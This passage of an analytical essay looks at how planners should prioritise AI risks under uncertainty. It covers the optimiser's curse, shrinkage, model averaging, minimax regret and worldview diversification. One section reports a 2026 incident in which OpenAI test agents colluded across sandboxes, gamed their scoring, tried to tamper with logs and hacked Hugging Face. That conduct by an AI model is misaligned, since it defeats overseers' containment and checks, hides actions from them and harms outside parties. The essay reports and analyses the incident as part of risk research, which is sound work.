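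The scale affects the ranking because it equates a million deaths with $100 billion in losses. An essay in Breakthrough Journal describes the opposite problem in a 2025 RAND Corporation study of extinction, which ruled out nuclear war as a cause because there are too few warheads to kill everyone. A nuclear war could still kill hundreds of millions of people or even billions. So a planner who wants to prevent extinction and one who wants to prevent mass death could rank nuclear war very differently while agreeing on all the facts.

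Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which remedies would work, what they would cost or what side effects they would have. The weak version requires a rough ranking and knowledge of whether each remedy helps or harms. Planners have the ranking, but they know much less about the effects of the remedies.

Specialists' worries may also be biased. On the Effective Altruism Forum, bgarfinkel observes that people who study existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. Suppose people give each of ten dangers a 10% chance of being disastrous, and good evidence would clear nine of them and confirm one. Most of the dangers that researchers can study will fall below 10%, while a danger that nobody can study will stay at 10% and rank above them, although nobody has learned anything new about it.

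Researchers can study climate change with tested models and past temperatures. For misaligned AI, they have mostly had analogies, abstract arguments and experiments on systems that may be very unlike future ones. Even so, bgarfinkel thinks it can be rational to worry most about misalignment, since nobody can rule it out. But with so little evidence, people's estimates of the risk depend heavily on their initial guesses. He thinks some people start near 50% and wait for evidence to lower their estimate, while others, including him, start low and wait for arguments to raise it.

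### The Hugging Face incident as a test

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 provided some of the missing evidence. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, with each agent in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on the whole test. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 of them took part in hacking Hugging Face.

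Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, and two METR employees spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. In their full report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly a way of finding out how the scoring worked. OpenAI published its own findings the same day, though Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company still hadn't disclosed everything.

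The familiar risk model in which developers reward the wrong thing best predicted the agents' attack on Hugging Face. Brookings had described this model a year earlier, with the example of an AI system that learned to collect points in a racing game by going in circles instead of finishing. Brookings also called AI systems tools that do what people tell them, with no goals of their own. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but the attack fits Brookings' warning that a system can pursue a badly specified task in ways its developers never wanted.

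People who fear an AI takeover had predicted other parts of the incident, such as secret cooperation and attempts to hide it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to The Nation. She worried that future groups of agents would hide their actions better. But cheating on a test is a much narrower aim than taking control of the world, and the incident doesn't show that one leads to the other.

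The *Breakthrough Journal* essay blames training and poor containment. OpenAI had rewarded cheating that it failed to notice, set the agents impossible tasks, given them almost unlimited computing power and deliberately switched off standard safeguards. The essay says there is little evidence that the agents acted of their own accord, and that the focus on misalignment takes time and attention from the more obvious danger of people misusing AI. *The Nation* reports that other observers also thought first of misuse, since criminals could direct a similar swarm at a government website or a water plant.

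These readings conflict less than they appear to. Accidentally rewarding a model for cheating is one way to produce misalignment, so the essay's explanation supports that risk model even though the essay rejects the word. The essay calls the concept incoherent because people describe a model as misaligned both when it obeys a request for a bioweapon and when it disobeys an instruction not to hack. Calling the first case misuse and only the second misalignment removes the confusion.

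The essay also compares such tests to test flights, which push a prototype to extremes to reveal its faults. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that commercial products would behave the same way. But a test flight is supposed to endanger only the crew, and this test harmed another company. Poor containment at OpenAI can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had hacked other companies too, though all three may have made similar mistakes, since they train and test agents in similar ways.

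Some critics dismissed the reports altogether. The Nation says that Gebru refused to spend time explaining why the Cookie Monster isn't real, and that others called the warnings marketing. Marketing probably doesn't explain these incidents, because outside investigators uncovered many of them and OpenAI was slow to confirm some.

People can also draw different conclusions without disagreeing about the incident. Suppose two readers both think such an attack was three times as likely if AI is on course for a takeover as if it isn't. By the standard rule for updating probabilities, a reader who began with a 50% chance of takeover should now put it at 75%, while one who began with 1% should put it at only about 3%. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 49 to about 72 percentage points.

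More evidence about the cause could help decide between the two readings. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behaviour, whether the agents would have done anything worse, and whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. *Breakthrough Journal*'s reading would look stronger if correcting the rewards also stopped agents from cheating in new settings, and Cotra's would look stronger if the cheating returned in a form that was harder to detect.

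OpenAI can improve its sandboxes and monitor messages between agents before that question is answered, since both readings support doing so. The choice of reading matters much more when deciding whether to halt development for a long time, which would be very expensive and unnecessary if better containment were enough.

### Would agreement about the risks end the dispute?

Grunewald's view that agreement about the risks would end the dispute over distraction is strongest when the agreed risk is either large or tiny. If everyone accepted that AI had more than a 10% chance of killing all humans within a few decades, he wrote, they would all make preventing it a priority. If everyone knew the chance was tiny, nobody would want to spend time on it.

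In the forecasting project, the worried group's estimate of the risk was more than 160 times the sceptics' estimate, which can easily explain why some people see the risk as an emergency and others see it as a distraction. But people who agreed on a figure in between, such as 1%, could still disagree about what to do. One might think alignment research is close to succeeding, while another might think it is hopeless and prefer to fund work against discrimination.

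Even if they agreed on every probability, they might still disagree about how bad each outcome would be. Saeri and colleagues had to put deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy on one scale, and they ask how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression.

Timing also affects priorities. The two groups nearly agreed on the chance of severe damage over the next thousand years, putting it at 40% and 30%. But someone who expects AI to take over from humans in 2045 has a much stronger reason to spend money on alignment this decade than someone who expects it in 2450.

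Grunewald also suspected that people couldn't settle the question of distraction while they disagreed so strongly about the risks. But distraction may be easier to study than the risks themselves. After eight weeks of argument, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk had moved from 0.10% to 0.12%. Hoes and Gilardi could test whether extinction headlines reduced concern about other harms without first getting anyone to agree on the chance of extinction.

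## How should estimates be corrected when the risk model may be wrong?

Planners can't wait for specialists to agree, so they have to act on risk models that may be wrong. One response is to keep the usual aim of maximising *expected value*, the average benefit of a choice with each outcome weighted by its probability, but correct the estimates used to calculate it. These corrections address *model error*, a fault in a risk model's structure or assumptions. An unlikely outcome can occur without model error, so a model that correctly gives a disaster a 1% chance is still correct if the disaster happens.

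### The chance that an argument is flawed

Suppose a safety study concludes that a technology has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. That figure assumes that the study's argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use a basic rule of probability to allow for the chance that it isn't:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given that". If there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 2% chance of the catastrophe when it is, the second half of the formula is 0.02 × 0.05, or one in a thousand. The first half adds less than one in a million. The corrected risk is therefore about a thousand times the study's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the study is wrong.

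The correction matters much less when the original estimate isn't tiny. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave misalignment about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If we again assume a 5% chance that the argument is wrong, and a 2% chance of catastrophe if it is, the estimate falls only to about 16%. Very high estimates fall and very low ones rise because the probability of catastrophe is probably less extreme if the argument fails.

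So the formula mainly affects people who think a risk is negligible. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), the full report on the forecasting project with worried and sceptical groups, gives the worried group's final estimate of existential catastrophe as 20% and the sceptics' as 0.12%. If each group allowed a 10% chance that the other was right, the worried group's estimate would fall to 18% and the sceptics' would rise to 2.1%. The worried group's estimate would then be less than nine times the sceptics', down from more than 160 times. But the participants were giving their overall judgement, which may already have allowed for errors in their own reasoning, in which case the formula would count that doubt twice.

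The formula also makes it harder to meet Price's suggested limit of one in 10 million. To meet it, someone who is 99.9% sure of an argument for dismissing AI risk must also believe that the chance of disaster is below one in 10,000 if the argument fails.

### Choosing the two extra numbers

The 5% and the 2% are hard to justify. With 1% and 0.1% instead, the corrected risk in the first example would be about one in 90,000, and with 20% and 10% it would be one in 50. Both pairs could seem reasonable to somebody, yet the results differ by a factor of nearly 2,000.

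Studies of published papers give some evidence of how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. This is a minimum for the share of flawed papers, because many flaws aren't obvious and serious enough to lead to a retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

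Ord and colleagues suggest looking separately for errors in the calculations, the model and the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one kind of lithium, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was far too low because his theory was incomplete. Nobody in his day knew that radioactive decay was heating the Earth.

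AI risk models rarely contain enough arithmetic for calculation errors to be the main worry. Omissions like the one at Castle Bravo seem more likely. For example, a model that represented each AI agent separately would have left out the cooperation among the 1,200 agents in OpenAI's test.

There is much less evidence about how dangerous the world would be if a reassuring argument failed. Ord and colleagues faced this problem with particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. Physicists had estimated that the risk of one American collider doing so through a hypothetical substance called strange matter was below two in a billion per year. Their calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far greater than the risk the calculation was supposed to measure.

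The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the safety argument. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but if such an event had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be alive to observe it. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. The case supports the warning that expert safety arguments can be flawed, but it also shows that planners shouldn't assume the risk is high whenever a reassuring argument fails.

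Ord and colleagues worked backwards from the amount of risk people might accept from the Large Hadron Collider. If the limit were 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% for the collider to be acceptable. They could think of no good reason to be confident that it was that low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) adds that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had co-written an analysis of the danger from black holes, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to make a figure that small a useful estimate of the actual risk.

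Several independent arguments are more reassuring than one very confident one. Mangano and his co-author argued that black holes made in the collider would evaporate. If they didn't evaporate, they should be unable to lose their electric charge, which a dangerous black hole would have to do. If that was wrong too, they would either grow too slowly to threaten the Earth or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent one-in-100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million.

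Someone who doubts that AI could cause extinction can use the same strategy. They might argue that progress will slow down, that developers will keep control of capable systems, and that governments would contain an escape. These arguments aren't fully independent, because very fast progress would also give developers and governments less time to react.

Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but Ord and colleagues argue that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. The two unknown risks cancel out, so the correction gives no reason to avoid dropping the pencil. The unknown dangers may not cancel out for proposals such as a long halt to AI development, so a planner has to consider possible flaws in the case for halting as well as in the case for continuing.

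### The optimiser's curse

When a planner compares many risks, some estimates will be too high and others too low, even if they are right on average. An option is more likely to rank first if its estimate is too high, so the option that looks best is probably less good than it looks. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and recommended a correction it calls disciplined scepticism.

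In their simplest example, three options are equally good and each estimate has a standard deviation of one, a measure of how far it typically misses. The highest estimate is on average 0.85 too high, and with ten options this rises to 1.54. With 24, the number of AI risks that Saeri and colleagues' experts rated, it would be nearly two standard deviations too high if the errors were independent.

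The overestimate shrinks when one option really is much better than the rest, because the planner then usually picks it for its true value rather than for an error in its estimate. But it shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In *Correction to* "The Optimizer's Curse" (2007), they fixed an error in their simulation, which raised the average overestimate for three options truly worth −1, 0 and 1 from 0.22 to 0.54. Their qualitative conclusion still held, but the mistake was the kind of calculation error that Ord and colleagues warned about a year later.

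*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the effect is general. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. The best option's estimate is right on average, and its true value is at least as high as the chosen option's. So on average, the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as its true value, and usually higher.

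An inflated estimate doesn't always lead to a bad choice. In the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse is over-optimism about an option that may still be the best. If the estimates for all AI risks are equally unreliable, the planner should still rank the risks in the same order. The over-optimism does more harm when the planner compares the top AI risk with something outside the list.

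Errors that the estimates share also matter less for the ranking. Smith and Winkler give the example of several ways to run a research project, all of which depend on the same guess about whether the technology will work. If that guess is too high, every option looks too good and none gains an advantage. Estimates for misuse, misalignment and power concentration may also depend on the same assumption about how fast AI will progress.

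### Shrinking the estimates

The curse can change the ranking when some estimates are much less reliable than others. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards a *prior*, which is what the planner would have believed before seeing the estimate. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. If the prior and the errors both follow a bell curve, the formula is:

Corrected estimate = *m* + *k*(*x* − *m*)

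where *k* = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

In this formula, *x* is the original estimate and *m* is the average of the prior. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. The prior variance measures how much the true values differ between options, and the error variance measures how unreliable the estimate is. A perfectly reliable estimate has a *k* of 1 and doesn't change, while a very unreliable one moves nearly all the way to *m*.

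Suppose a planner scores AI risks by the benefit of extra work on each. The prior has an average of 1 and a variance of 1. A speculative risk gets an estimate of 10 with an error variance of 9, so *k* is 0.1 and the estimate falls to 1.9. A well-studied risk gets an estimate of 4 with an error variance of 1, so *k* is 0.5 and the estimate falls to 2.5. The well-studied risk now ranks first, even though the speculative risk's original estimate was two and a half times as high.

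In the earlier model of a fixed budget with logarithmic returns, the speculative risk would get 71% of the money under the original scores and 43% under the corrected ones. If the corrected scores are right, using the original ones wastes about 16% of the budget. Shrinkage can change the allocation even when it doesn't change the ranking. If both estimates had an error variance of 9, the speculative risk's score would fall to 1.9 and the other's to 1.3. The speculative risk would still rank first, but it would get 59% of the money instead of 71%.

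### Where does the prior come from?

Ben-Haim objects that this method requires the planner to choose a prior. The result can depend heavily on that choice. The next table keeps the prior's average at 1 and changes only its variance.

| Prior variance | Speculative risk (estimate 10, error variance 9) | Well-studied risk (estimate 4, error variance 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
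| 9 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 4 |

A planner who thinks that risks differ greatly in importance should therefore rank the speculative one first. Planners can't avoid the problem by refusing to choose a prior, as the last row shows. Taking the original estimates at face value gives the same answer as a prior under which enormous scores are as plausible as ordinary ones, which is a strong and rather strange assumption.

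Companies that run many experiments can base the prior on their own records. Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reports that a version of the method reduced bias more than existing methods in evaluations at Meta, even when some of its assumptions were badly wrong. But Meta can test a product and see what happens, whereas nobody has a record of past attempts to prevent AI takeovers on which to base a prior.

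Charity evaluation lies somewhere between these cases. GiveWell (2011) argued that donors who rely entirely on an explicit formula with many guessed inputs should adjust the result using a prior. It thought that people could rarely make this adjustment by formula either, so it left a large role for intuition. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, GiveWell acknowledges that it doesn't know whether its way of handling the optimiser's curse is correct, because it rarely observes the true values. In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), a former GiveWell analyst doubts that the data needed for the correction exist in most cases where donors would want it.

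A badly chosen prior can lead a planner to dismiss a speculative risk that is real. Under the bell curve in the example, a true score of 10 would be nine standard deviations above average, so a planner who adopts that prior has almost ruled out such a score before looking at any evidence.

Another prior might fit ordinary experience about as well. Suppose 99% of options score 1 and the other 1% score 100, and that an option that scores 100 is four times as likely to get a favourable study as one that scores 1. After one such study, the option has only about a 4% chance of scoring 100, but its expected score is 4.8, nearly twice the well-studied risk's 2.5. The planner can't use past experience with typical options to determine which prior is right, because the two differ mainly over rare cases.

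For AI, choosing a prior means choosing which past events to learn from. The formula therefore makes the disagreement between the forecasting project's sceptics and its worried group more precise, but doesn't resolve it. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and would shrink a high estimate of extinction risk almost to zero. The worried group started from the fate of other large animals, and would shrink it much less.

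Shrinkage can also keep a neglected risk neglected. If hardly anyone studies AI-enabled power concentration, estimates of it will be unreliable. The formula then reduces them sharply, and a funder who therefore gives the risk little money will learn little more about it. This is a strong reason not to base spending on shrunken estimates alone, though it doesn't show that the unreliable estimate was right. A planner can accept the lower estimate for now and still pay for research that would make it more reliable.

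### Averaging over several risk models

Planners who find more than one risk model plausible can average the models' estimates, weighting each by how confident they are that the model is right. The formula from Ord and colleagues is a simple case that averages a study's own estimate with the one that would apply if the study were wrong.

One model may imply that the best division of a budget between two risks is 80/20, while an equally credible model implies 20/80. The average is 50/50. With logarithmic returns, this even split wastes 17.5% of the budget compared with the best division, whichever model is right.

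Backing one model wastes none of the budget if that model is right, but about 56% of it if the model is wrong. The loss formula used earlier scores these outcomes as 0 and 0.83, which average 0.42. That is as bad as losing 34% of the budget for certain, and nearly twice the loss from an even split.

The next table shows what happens when the planner has more confidence in the first model.

| Confidence in the first model | Best division | Loss from the best division | Loss from backing the first model |
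|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50/50 | 17.5% | 34% |
| 75% | 65/35 | 14% | 19% |
| 90% | 74/26 | 7% | 8% |

A planner who is justifiably 90% confident in a model gains almost nothing from averaging. Averaging also helps little when the planner has given a rival model too little weight. If the models are in fact equally credible, the 74/26 split loses 28% and the 80/20 split loses 34%.

The advantage of an even split also depends on diminishing returns. If returns were constant, splitting the money between two equally credible models would do no better on average than spending it all on either one, although the result would vary less.

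When a remedy for one risk increases another, averaging across models can cancel out the remedy's estimated benefit. In the earlier example, restricting advanced AI to a few developers lowered or raised the total risk by one percentage point, depending on which model was right. If we consider the two models equally likely to be right, the average effect is zero.

The choice of models to average is itself uncertain. An average over published risk models would leave out most of the "other" scenarios that AI safety researchers had in mind in the 2020 survey. Some planners may also refuse to say how credible each model is, and they need a rule that doesn't use probabilities.

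### How much is it worth to find out?

Economists call the benefit of learning something before making a decision the *value of information*. In the example with two equally credible models, a planner who knew which model was right could achieve as much with 82.5% of the budget as an even split of the whole budget would. It would therefore be worth spending up to 17.5% of the budget to find out, or $17.5 million of a $100 million budget.

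That is a maximum, because it assumes the research always gives the right answer. A study that identified the right model 80% of the time would be worth up to 6.4% of the budget, and one that was right 60% of the time would be worth up to 0.7%. Much of the available evidence about AI risk may be this weak. Even the best questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's project would each have closed only about 5% of the gap.

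Better questions could help. In another project, interviewers asked 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters which events would most change their minds about extinction. Among questions due for an answer in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. The comparison used forecasts from only eight superforecasters, so the factor of nine is very rough.

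Weak evidence can still be worth paying for if it costs little. For a field that spends $1 billion, 0.7% is $7 million. The short outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack cost a tiny fraction of that and provided details that both sides could use.

The funder also needs to learn which model is right before the money is spent. If a funder spends the same amount each year for ten years and learns this after five, only half the spending can benefit. If returns diminish separately in each year, the information is then worth about 9% of the budget instead of 17.5%. Waiting to spend until the answer is known would avoid that loss but leave the risks unreduced in the meantime.

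*The Funder's Meta-Problem* (Naguib, 2023) simulates a charitable funder who must repeatedly choose between supporting programmes and re-evaluating them. Funders who relied on a single study did much worse than those who used probabilities to decide when a new evaluation was worthwhile. The simulation suits programmes that researchers can test repeatedly. A funder can repeatedly measure whether a monitor catches deceptive AI agents, but not whether it prevents extinction.

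Even perfect information is worthless if it wouldn't change what the planner does. In the earlier example, outside audits reduced the risk equally under both models, so a planner who can afford them gains nothing by first finding out which model is right. If the planner is considering restrictions instead, knowing the right model would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point on average, because the planner could impose them only if misuse was the larger danger.

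## When is it better to hedge than to follow the best estimate?

To average several risk models, a planner has to know how likely each one is to be right. Some researchers doubt that anyone can know this for AI and want decision rules that don't rest on a single set of probabilities. Most of these rules lead to *hedging*, which means spreading effort so that the result is tolerable under several risk models.

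### Minimax regret

Suppose power concentration is the main danger from AI in model A, and misuse is the main danger in model B. Plan A spends the whole budget on power concentration, plan B spends it all on misuse, and a third plan splits the money. The benefits in this table are invented.

| Plan | Benefit if model A is right | Benefit if model B is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 1 | 9 |
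| Plan B | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Split | 7 | 7 | 3 |

*Regret* is the gap between what a plan achieves and what the best plan would have achieved under the same model. If model B is right, plan A achieves 1 and plan B would have achieved 10, so plan A's regret is 9. The *minimax regret* rule is to choose the plan with the smallest maximum regret, which here is the split.

This calculation doesn't use probabilities, so the answer is the same however confident the planner is in either model. Expected value gives a different answer when confidence is high. If *p* is the probability that model A is right, plan A has an expected benefit of 10*p* + (1 − *p*), which exceeds the split's 7 when *p* is above two-thirds. Similarly, plan B is best when *p* is below one-third. When *p* is between one-third and two-thirds, the split is best under both rules.

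For someone who is 95% sure of model A, plan A has an expected value of 9.55, and choosing the split gives up more than a quarter of that. Choosing the split makes sense only if the planner has little faith in the 95% estimate. Minimax regret is therefore a poor rule for people with good evidence, though it works better for those who suspect their confidence is misplaced.

The rule also favours splitting when doing so doesn't increase expected value. If returns were constant, the split would achieve 5.5 under both models, and plan A would do better on average whenever model A was more likely than not. But the split's largest regret would be 4.5, half that of plan A or plan B.

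A stranger problem is that adding a plan nobody would choose can change which plan is chosen. Suppose someone proposes restricting advanced AI to a few developers, which achieves 17 if misuse is the main danger (model B) but does 10 units of harm if power concentration is. Its largest regret is 20, the worst of the four plans. But it raises the best possible result under model B from 10 to 17, so the split's largest regret rises from 3 to 10 while plan B's stays at 9. A planner who minimizes the largest regret should now put everything into misuse, even though the results of the split and plan B have not changed.

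### Plans that do acceptably in many scenarios

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed *robust decision making*, a method that tests plans against hundreds or thousands of scenarios instead of two models. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) warns that searching for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous, and presents the method as a way to make better decisions without better predictions.

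Planners start with the plans they are already considering. Analysts use a computer model to simulate each plan in every scenario, then look for what the failures have in common. The planners then change a plan to remove its weakness and test it again.

In an early application, researchers compared a carbon tax with a combination of the tax and subsidies for cleaner technology. They generated 1,611 scenarios that all matched the previous 50 years of economic data but differed in 30 uncertain inputs, such as how quickly businesses learn about new technology from one another. The combination did best except when technology would spread easily and climate damage would be small. In those scenarios the tax alone did slightly better. People who disagreed about the probability of serious climate damage could therefore agree on the combination, unless they were confident that both conditions would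 hold.

AI catastrophes have no 50-year record to test scenarios against, so planners have to choose the scenarios by judgement. That choice can decide the result, and so can the minimum benefit they count as acceptable. If the planner in the earlier example requires a benefit of at least 6, the split is acceptable under both models. If the planner requires 8, the split fails under both, while plan A and plan B each pass under one.

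Suppose the planner keeps the standard of 8 but replaces model A with three versions that differ only in the country where a takeover begins. Plan A now passes in three of the four scenarios and plan B in one, although nobody has learned anything new about either risk. Counting scenarios this way has the same effect as giving model A a probability of 75%.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether the method's rule, which philosophers call robust satisficing, seems sensible only because people implicitly rely on probabilities. They also ask why a planner should settle for an acceptable result instead of looking for the best one. A water company can answer that running out of water is much worse than having slightly too much. That answer is harder to use for extinction, because no plan rules it out in every scenario. The planner has to ask how likely extinction is under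 each plan, which again means relying on probabilities.

Leaving out a scenario is a more serious problem than including one twice. Testing American pandemic plans against a thousand kinds of influenza might never have revealed their lack of diagnostic tests, which mattered when COVID-19 arrived.

The method is useful for finding weaknesses even when it can't identify the best plan. Anyone who tested the plan to restrict AI to a few developers would soon find that it fails when those developers abuse their position. They could then add safeguards such as outside audits and test how much abuse the revised plan could withstand.

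### Dividing money among worldviews

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had to choose among causes that are even harder to compare than AI risks, including global catastrophes, aid to the world's poorest people and the welfare of farm animals. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), he called for substantial spending on each worldview that a funder finds highly plausible. By *worldview* he means a set of very debatable beliefs that favour one kind of giving. These include both factual beliefs and moral values, such as how much a chicken's suffering matters.

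Karnofsky's first reason is diminishing returns. He guesses that in causes such as AI risk or farm animal welfare, giving ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a funder has ten equal budgets and ten worldviews, one of which is five times as good as each of the others. One budget achieves 5 units of good under the best worldview and 1 unit under any other. Putting all ten budgets into the best worldview achieves 10 units, while giving each worldview one budget achieves 14. By the same arithmetic, putting everything into the best worldview would do more good only if it were more than nine times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky accepts that diminishing returns can't justify spreading the money if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude.

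This is ordinary expected-value reasoning. Karnofsky says a charity has less reason than an investor to fear failure, because achieving nothing carries no special penalty comparable to going bankrupt.

He also appeals to fairness. People with different values who don't yet know which of them will be rich might agree that whoever gets the money will support everyone's most important causes. By his estimate, the rich person would lose only half the good they could have done by their own standards, and everyone else would gain a great deal. *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, from Good Ventures, the foundation that Open Philanthropy advised, compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets and agree to share any winnings.

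Hedging also has practical benefits. A funder with staff in several fields can expand quickly in one of them if it changes its mind. Some fields also produce results within a few years, so staff can learn whether their judgement is good, which is difficult when the aim is to prevent a rare catastrophe.

A funder might try to avoid this by averaging over the worldviews, but the average can depend on the unit, even when the funder's beliefs stay the same. Suppose the funder gives equal weight to two views, one on which a chicken's life is worth a hundredth of a human life and one on which it is worth nothing. Measured in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.005 on average, enough for very cheap animal campaigns to beat most aid to people. Measured in chicken lives, a human is worth 100 on the first view and an unlimited number on the second, so the average is unlimited and aid to people always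 ranks higher.

This problem mostly doesn't arise when comparing AI risks. People who disagree about whether misuse or misalignment will kill more people are all counting deaths, so they can average their estimates. The problem matters more in the dispute over whether to prioritize extinction or present harms, because that dispute is partly about how much to value people who haven't been born.

### How large should each share be?

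In 2018, Open Philanthropy explained how it expected to divide its money among worldviews, into what it called buckets. Staff would consider how plausible they found each worldview, then increase the share of any with unusually good opportunities or much more at stake. They would also set aside money for practical reasons, such as keeping good scientific advisers. Each interested staff member would write down their preferred division, and after discussing the differences, the funders would decide.

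Open Philanthropy once expected to recommend at least half of its money for improving humanity's long-term prospects and about 10% for straightforward charity with well-understood benefits. It put AI risk and pandemics in the same long-term category. Splitting the money this way could protect malaria grants from enthusiasm about AI, but it wouldn't stop work on misalignment from crowding out work on pandemics or power concentration within the long-term share.

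One objection is that separate budgets can fund contradictory projects. Suppose staff who worry about misuse spend $10 million campaigning to restrict open release of AI models, while colleagues who worry about power concentration spend $10 million campaigning to protect it. If the campaigns cancel out, the funder has spent $20 million with no effect. Both teams would do better to fund something they all value, such as outside audits. Open Philanthropy does imagine its worldviews as people who can make deals with one another, but staff would have to notice the conflict and someone would have to enforce the deal.

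Fixed shares can also be inconsistent over time, as *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) argues. Suppose the last $1 million spent on present harms prevents 100 unfair dismissals each year. The last $1 million spent on extinction risk lowers that risk by one in a million this year and, thanks to a new technique, by two in a million next year. The funder could move $1 million from extinction risk to present harms this year, then move the same amount the other way next year. Compared with keeping the shares fixed, this would prevent the same number of dismissals over the two years and lower extinction risk by an extra one in a million.

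Negotiation doesn't fully solve this. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* points out that the result would depend on arbitrary things, such as how stubborn each side is. It suggests that a funder may do better to ask directly how much it values one outcome relative to another.

The number of categories is arbitrary as well. Open Philanthropy considered four worldviews, which focused on either the near or the long term and either included or excluded animals. It then treated the two long-term worldviews as nearly the same, because they lead to similar work. Long-term work would get half the money if it were divided equally among four worldviews, but a third if it were divided equally among three. Open Philanthropy avoided this problem by not planning equal shares, and described an even split as "a blunt and unprincipled approach to uncertainty". But setting unequal shares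 requires estimating how plausible each worldview is, and hedging was supposed to make that kind of estimate unnecessary.

### Are extinction probabilities reliable enough for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using probabilities of extinction in policy at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government owes people a justification when it limits their freedom, and that forecasters can't provide one.

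An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction from AI to allow this kind of estimate. Astronomers can estimate the risk from huge asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts because they understand the physics well, but nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times smaller.

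A good record on other questions doesn't show whose estimate of a rare risk to trust. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which forecaster was better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

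They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Averaging many forecasts doesn't remove a bias that most forecasters share.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that do good even if the risk is negligible. In a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue for *resilience*, society's ability to limit damage and recover from it. A hospital with good backups, for example, can restore its records after a cyberattack whether the attacker was a criminal, a foreign army or a rogue AI agent.

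But a government that refuses to estimate a probability still has to accept or reject each policy, and its choice implies a judgment about that probability. Price's rule for deciding when to act on a warning illustrates this. Suppose a restriction would cost $10 billion and might avert a disaster costing $10 trillion. Judged by expected cost alone, rejecting the restriction makes sense only if the chance that it would avert the disaster is below one in 1,000. A government that rejects it on those grounds is assuming the chance is that low, even if it never states a figure.

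Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. If so, we can reject them without assuming that the risk is small. But this claim is also a prediction about an unprecedented future. A commenter on the essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident of it when forecasts are so unreliable, and whether policies shouldn't also have to do good if the risk is high.

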